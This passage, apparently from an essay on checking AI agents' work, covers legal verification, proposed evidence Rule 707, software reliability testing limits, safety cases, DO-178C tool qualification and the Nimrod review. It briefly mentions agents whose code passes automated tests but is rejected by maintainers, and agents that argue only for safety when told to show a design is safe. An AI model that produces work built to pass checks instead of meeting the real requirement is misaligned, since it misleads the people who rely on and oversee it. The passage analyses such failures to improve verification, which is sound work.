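A lawyer checking the brief spends most of the time reading authorities, at 15 minutes each. Confirming a clause takes two minutes because the lawyer reads only the marked passage. To look for missed clauses, the lawyer reads a random 100 of the other 400 contracts in full, at ten minutes each.

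Sampling works for the contracts because the lawyer has all of them, whereas nobody has a complete list of the cases a brief should cite. Williams makes the same point about *technology-assisted review*, in which software searches a fixed set of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers can use a labelled sample to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, and US courts have accepted the method for over a decade.

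Even if the 100 sampled contracts contain no missed clauses, the 300 unread ones could plausibly contain up to ten. If one missed clause could ruin the deal, the lawyer has to read all 400, and the time saved drops to about 12 hours, or 15%, the same as for the brief. The paradox is strongest where the client can't tolerate a single miss, even when each check is simple.

Some checks take little effort even in demanding work. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave a model tax problems with contradictory facts. The model worked through the contradiction and gave a confident answer when asked to solve the problems, but it reported the conflict when asked to check the facts. The check took one extra request. Before drafting the tenant's brief, a lawyer could likewise ask whether the lease and the emails give the same move-out date.

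### How much checking lawyers owe

The American Bar Association (ABA) gave its main advice on the subject in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Lawyers should reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, and how much they check should depend on the tool and the task. Earlier testing of the tool can justify less checking if it gives the lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

This is sensible but assumes evidence that lawyers rarely have. Williams finds that New York's rules and guidance repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured, and use training, checklists and signed certificates instead. A certificate confirms that somebody reviewed the filing, but not that the review would have caught a mistake.

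A firm can collect some of this evidence itself. It could give the agent the facts from 20 finished briefs with known adverse authorities and count how many of those authorities the agent finds. The result would apply only to similar work, since an agent that finds nearly every adverse case on one state's housing law may miss many on patents.

Court rules tend to emphasise the checks that are easiest to do. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule requiring anyone who files an AI-assisted document to make sure it contains no fabricated cases or other material. In May, Florida began requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Neither check would reveal the decision missing from the tenant's brief. The ABA's model rules require lawyers to disclose binding authority directly against them, but only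 if they know about it.

### AI output as evidence

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 concerns AI output used as evidence to help a judge or jury decide what happened, rather than as argument in a brief. Suppose an employee presents in court an agent's estimate of the company's lost profits. If an accountant gave the same estimate as an expert witness, Rule 702 would require sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. It is less clear that Rule 702 covers an employee who merely ran the software.

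Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same requirements to the AI output. The version published for comment in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated evidence", which many people thought was too broad. In its report of 17 May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) narrowed the proposal to artificial intelligence and added a duty to warn the other side. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allow other proof in exceptional circumstances.

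The committee's draft note lists what a judge should consider:

- whether the input data are good enough for this case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it
- whether the other side knows enough about how it works

These questions cover both process and evidence, and the note allows strong results to make up for a process that nobody can explain. A judge should usually reject unexplained output, but an expert could overcome this by describing the system's training and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. For the lost-profits estimate, the company might compare the agent's earlier estimates for similar businesses with what those businesses later earned.

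The ABA opposes the rule because existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Rule 707 is still a proposal. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee decided in May not to publish the new draft for comment until it had consulted technology experts at its autumn meeting, and the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. For now, a party that offers AI output without an expert may have to meet only the authenticity rules,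 which set a much lower standard than the reliability rules.

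## Judging engineering work

Lawyers can correct a brief after filing it, but the first sign of a mistake in a bridge or a flight computer may be a collapse or a crash. Engineers therefore have to decide whether something is safe before anybody relies on it, and they can't determine by testing whether it is safe from the rarest and worst failures.

### Why testing isn't enough

A common target for critical aircraft equipment is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This sounds stricter than it is. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

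Suppose a tester runs the equipment for *T* hours and nothing fails. To show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours, the test has to be so long that equipment with exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance of getting through it:

e^(−*T* / 1,000,000,000) = 0.01, so *T* = ln(100) × 1,000,000,000, or about 4.6 billion hours

That is about 525,000 years. The reasoning is the same as for a clean sample of memos, but with hours instead of memos. A thousand copies running day and night would still need 525 years, and a single failure would make the test longer.

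Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined ways to shorten reliability tests. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Another is to run the tests faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a month, because testers could finish in 16 days if each input took a tenth of a second. A flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so its test would take more than a million years at that speed.

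Computers are now much faster, and in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation makes very long tests feasible, but the result then depends on whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are right. An agent might run millions of simulated landings overnight, but if the simulator gets crosswinds wrong, they will all contain the same error.

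Testing alone can be enough for less demanding reliability targets. Showing that a system fails less than once per 1,000 hours takes about 4,600 hours of testing without a failure, or 27 weeks on one machine.

### What design and process can add

Engineers can't wait 525,000 years, so they also look at how a product was designed and built. They prefer simple designs and small changes to designs that already work. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that critical systems need designs that make proof and reliability analysis manageable. An evaluator can likewise ask an agent for a design that is easy to check, even if it is a little heavier or slower than the best one the agent can find.

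Good design can rule out failures that no practical test would reveal. If a metal stop prevents a valve from opening too far, nobody has to estimate how often the software might try to open it further. But the finished product may differ from the design, so somebody still has to inspect and test it. A formal proof has a similar limit, because it covers only a mathematical description of the system, which may leave out the possibility that a sensor ices up.

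A method's good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After six successes in six projects, that is 7/8, which leaves a one in eight chance that the next product misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. A long test without failures raises confidence, but not enough to show that the product meets a one-in-a-billion failure target.

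Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody could validate such extreme reliability in complex software. In their 2011 article they stood by this and wrote that society can instead use the system with limited confidence, decline to use it, or openly accept a less demanding target, at least at first.

### A safety case for a beam

Engineers often organise their evidence in a safety case, which has three parts. The *claim* states what is supposed to be true, the *evidence* includes calculations and test results, and the *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA, teaches this structure in *MASSC Issue 3*, and the country's nuclear regulator, the ONR, explains it to its inspectors.

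Suppose an agent chooses steel beams for an upper floor. Each beam spans 6 metres, and the beams are 3 metres apart. The agent picks a standard size, IPE 300, and claims that the beams are strong enough in bending because the largest *bending moment*, the turning effect of the load on the beam, is less than the steel can resist.

The floor itself puts 5 kilonewtons (kN) on each metre of beam. The agent allows 3 kN per square metre for people and furniture, which adds 9 kN per metre. The European standards (Eurocodes) multiply the two loads by safety factors of 1.35 and 1.5, for a total of 20.25 kN per metre.

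bending moment = load × span² / 8 = 20.25 × 36 / 8, or about 91 kN·m

The beam can resist about 173 kN·m, so it seems to have plenty of strength to spare.

| Evidence | What the checker does | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compares them with the drawings and the client's brief | The dimensions match, but the agent assumed an office and the client wants to store archive files |
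| Governing standard | Looks up the factors and floor loads | The factors are right, but the recommended load for storage is 7.5 kN per square metre |
| Independent recalculation | Repeats the sum in different software | The answer is again 91 kN·m |
| Limiting cases | Sets the load to zero, then doubles the span | The moment drops to zero, then rises to four times its original value, as it should |
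| Physical test | Puts 9 kN per metre on a finished beam | The beam sags 8.5 mm, close to the predicted 8.7 mm |

With the storage load, the bending moment is 182 kN·m and the beam is too weak. The next size up, which resists about 221 kN·m, would be strong enough.

The last three checks miss the error because they all use the agent's load, so the checker should get the inputs from the client, not from the agent's calculation. The safety case should also list what it leaves out, such as the joints, the columns, fire, and whether the floor stops the beams from twisting.

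The same five kinds of evidence can be used to judge a control calculation, such as how fast software should close a valve. The limiting cases might include a valve that sticks and a sensor that stops sending readings.

### Tracing requirements in aircraft software

Aircraft software has far more parts than a beam, so developers need a systematic way to connect the evidence. They usually use DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets its regulations. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the standard sets objectives, describes activities that can meet them, and lists the evidence developers should produce. The objectives depend on the harm a failure could do, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level D (minor).

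A central requirement is *traceability*. Suppose the software must warn the crew within two seconds if cabin pressure drops too low. The developers link this requirement to more detailed requirements, the code that implements them, the tests and the test results. A reviewer can follow the links in either direction to find requirements with no test, which are gaps in the evidence, and code with no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

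For many objectives at the higher levels, DO-178C also requires *independence*, meaning that someone other than the author verifies the work. Otherwise, an agent that misreads "two seconds" as "twenty seconds" could make the same mistake in the code and the test and still produce a neat set of links between them.

But traceability can't show that a requirement is safe. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It did this as designed, and 346 people died in two crashes. The archive floor has the same kind of flaw, because the agent correctly designed a beam for the wrong load.

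### When a tool needs its own evidence

Engineers also use software tools to write and check code. They don't need separate evidence that a tool works if they fully verify its output, but they have to *qualify* the tool if they rely on unverified output to skip or automate a step that DO-178C requires. A separate document, DO-330, sets out the objectives, activities and records for qualification.

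There are five qualification levels, and level 1 is the strictest. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, summarises how they depend on the tool's role and the software's level:

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a mistake into the flight software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss a mistake, when developers also use the tool to justify cutting back other checks | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
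| Miss a mistake in the one check it performs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that writes Level A code would need level 1 qualification if nobody verified the code. Qualifying a large language model at that level would be very hard, because its developers can't fully specify how it will respond to every request. AI companies also update their models often, and the FAA expects an analysis of what a change affects whenever a developer modifies a previously qualified tool or its operating environment.

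The more practical option is to leave the agent unqualified and verify its output. A small, predictable checking program can do some of the verification, and at Level A it would need only qualification level 4 or 5. This resembles using Lean to check an AI's proof. Engineers would still have to verify whatever the program doesn't cover.

### What aviation regulators accept from AI

Regulators seem to be extending this principle to AI. In September, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. It said an organisation that relies on unverified output for safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA was describing its approach and did not create a new rule.

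Most of EASA's AI rulemaking concerns systems that assist or work alongside people in aviation. These systems raise different questions from AI that writes a test report. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Comments closed in March, and the agency had not responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal leaves generative AI for later. A separate standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, ED-324, is still a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

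The FAA's position is less clear. Unmanned Airspace reported that in 2024 the agency planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing their documents, and to discuss it with the agency early. The consultancy JDA Solutions expects the FAA to require independent verification of any AI-generated result that an applicant uses to show compliance. The firm's *BWB and AI* lists AI-generated safety assessments and verification results as unacceptable on their own. But this is the firm's reading of where policy is heading, and it acknowledges that parts of that policy are not yet codified.

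In November the FAA's administrator said the agency was also exploring AI to help certify new kinds of aircraft, according to Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*. If an applicant's agent and a regulator's agent tend to make the same mistakes, the regulator's review will add less protection than it appears to.

### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of all this paperwork is that a good process doesn't prove the product is good. The best-known example is the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that had been declared safe in a recent safety case. In September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

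Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review of 2009, describes what went wrong with the aircraft's safety case in a speech to nuclear engineers (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although it left 40% of the risks open or without proper safeguards. One of these was the risk of the fire that destroyed a Nimrod.

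Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to the review passage in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. That reasoning is weak. Littlewood and Strigini's mathematics shows that 30 years without a particular failure leaves an even chance of seeing it within the next 30, if the failure rate is constant and we know nothing else about the system. The Nimrod's record was even weaker evidence of safety, because the aircraft were ageing and the air force was using them more heavily.

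Haddon-Cave found a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Several would be easy for an agent to reproduce:

- They were long and repetitive, partly to justify the consultants' fees.
- They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
- They set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe.
- Their auditors checked the process and neglected the substance.

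An agent can write a 300-page safety case for a few dollars, so length no longer indicates that anyone has thought about the hazards. An agent told to "show that this floor is safe" may also look mainly for supporting evidence. The evaluator could ask a second agent, or preferably an engineer, to find the most likely way the floor could collapse.

### Replies to the criticism

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he doesn't want to abolish them. The Nimrod Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Nobody can test that conclusion, but it is plausible, because fuel could leak near pipes at 400 degrees in a compartment with no fire suppression. Someone who asked what could burn would have had a good chance of noticing the risk.

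The review recommended calling them "risk cases", shortening them, and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. An evaluator of agent work can likewise ask for two pages on the few hazards that could kill someone, with the rest in an appendix. For the archive floor, the evaluator should also ask the archivist how high the shelves will be.

Defenders of DO-178C can also reply that it requires much more than good habits, because developers must test the actual code and keep the results. Some have used Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to defend the previous version, DO-178B. They reason that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, regulators are right to certify software without that demonstration.

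Littlewood and Strigini reject this defence because the uncertainty remains whether or not anybody measures it. They see good practice as evidence that the software may have no faults, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. They also complain that the industry has collected little data on which practices work. For example, nobody systematically records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Their criticism is a fair reason to collect better evidence and state the remaining doubt, but dropping the process would leave regulators with even less evidence.

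### The engineer's seal

In the United States, plans for many buildings and public works need the seal of a licensed professional engineer, who takes legal responsibility for them. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics prohibits engineers from signing plans outside their competence or plans prepared without their direction and control. An agent can't hold a licence, so the responsibility stays with the engineer however much of the work the agent does.

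The NSPE's ethics board considered a case in which an engineer used AI to draft design documents and reviewed them only at a high level. The client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep proper control of the work, though it did not object to the use of AI itself.

The seal protects the public only if the engineer has time to check the work. Suppose an agent produces 100 beam calculations in an afternoon and each takes half an hour to review. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours, so an engineer who seals them the next morning can't have done it. Like a lawyer's certificate, the seal shows who is responsible, but not how likely that person was to find a mistake. An engineering firm could estimate that likelihood by planting a few errors like the one in the office load and counting how many its engineers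 catch before sealing.

### Tests of engineering agents

Tests of AI on engineering work differ in what they grade. Three from 2025 show the main approaches:

| Test | What the AI has to do | What the test mainly grades |
|---|---|---|
| FEABench | Solve physics and engineering problems with simulation software | The final number, with separate scores for the code |
| DrafterBench | Revise civil engineering drawings | The steps, by comparing the drawing operations with the expected ones |
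| EngDesign | Produce designs in nine fields of engineering | The working design, often by simulating it |

In FEABench, the best method produced instructions that the software could run 88% of the time. That is weak evidence that the answers were right, because a simulation of the archive floor with an office load would also run without errors. The models in these tests are now old, so the scores are less useful than the grading methods.

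Grading a working design comes closest to engineering practice, because any design that meets the requirements can pass. The grade still depends on which requirements the test includes. Maintainers in METR's study rejected much of the code that had passed automated tests, and a bracket could likewise be strong enough in simulation but impossible to manufacture.

In September 2026, EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries for its first "AI Olympics". One finalist, Xcert AI, helps engineers with certification and regulatory compliance. AVweb reports that people at EASA's conference voted for the winners. A vote can show which tools aviation professionals find promising, but a buyer also needs to know how often Xcert AI misses a requirement that applies.

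The archive floor would be a useful test case for any of these methods. An agent that assumed an office load could get full marks for its final number if the reference answer used the same load, and the beam would pass a simulation run with that load. To catch the mistake, the test has to include the client's brief and check that the agent chose the load from it.
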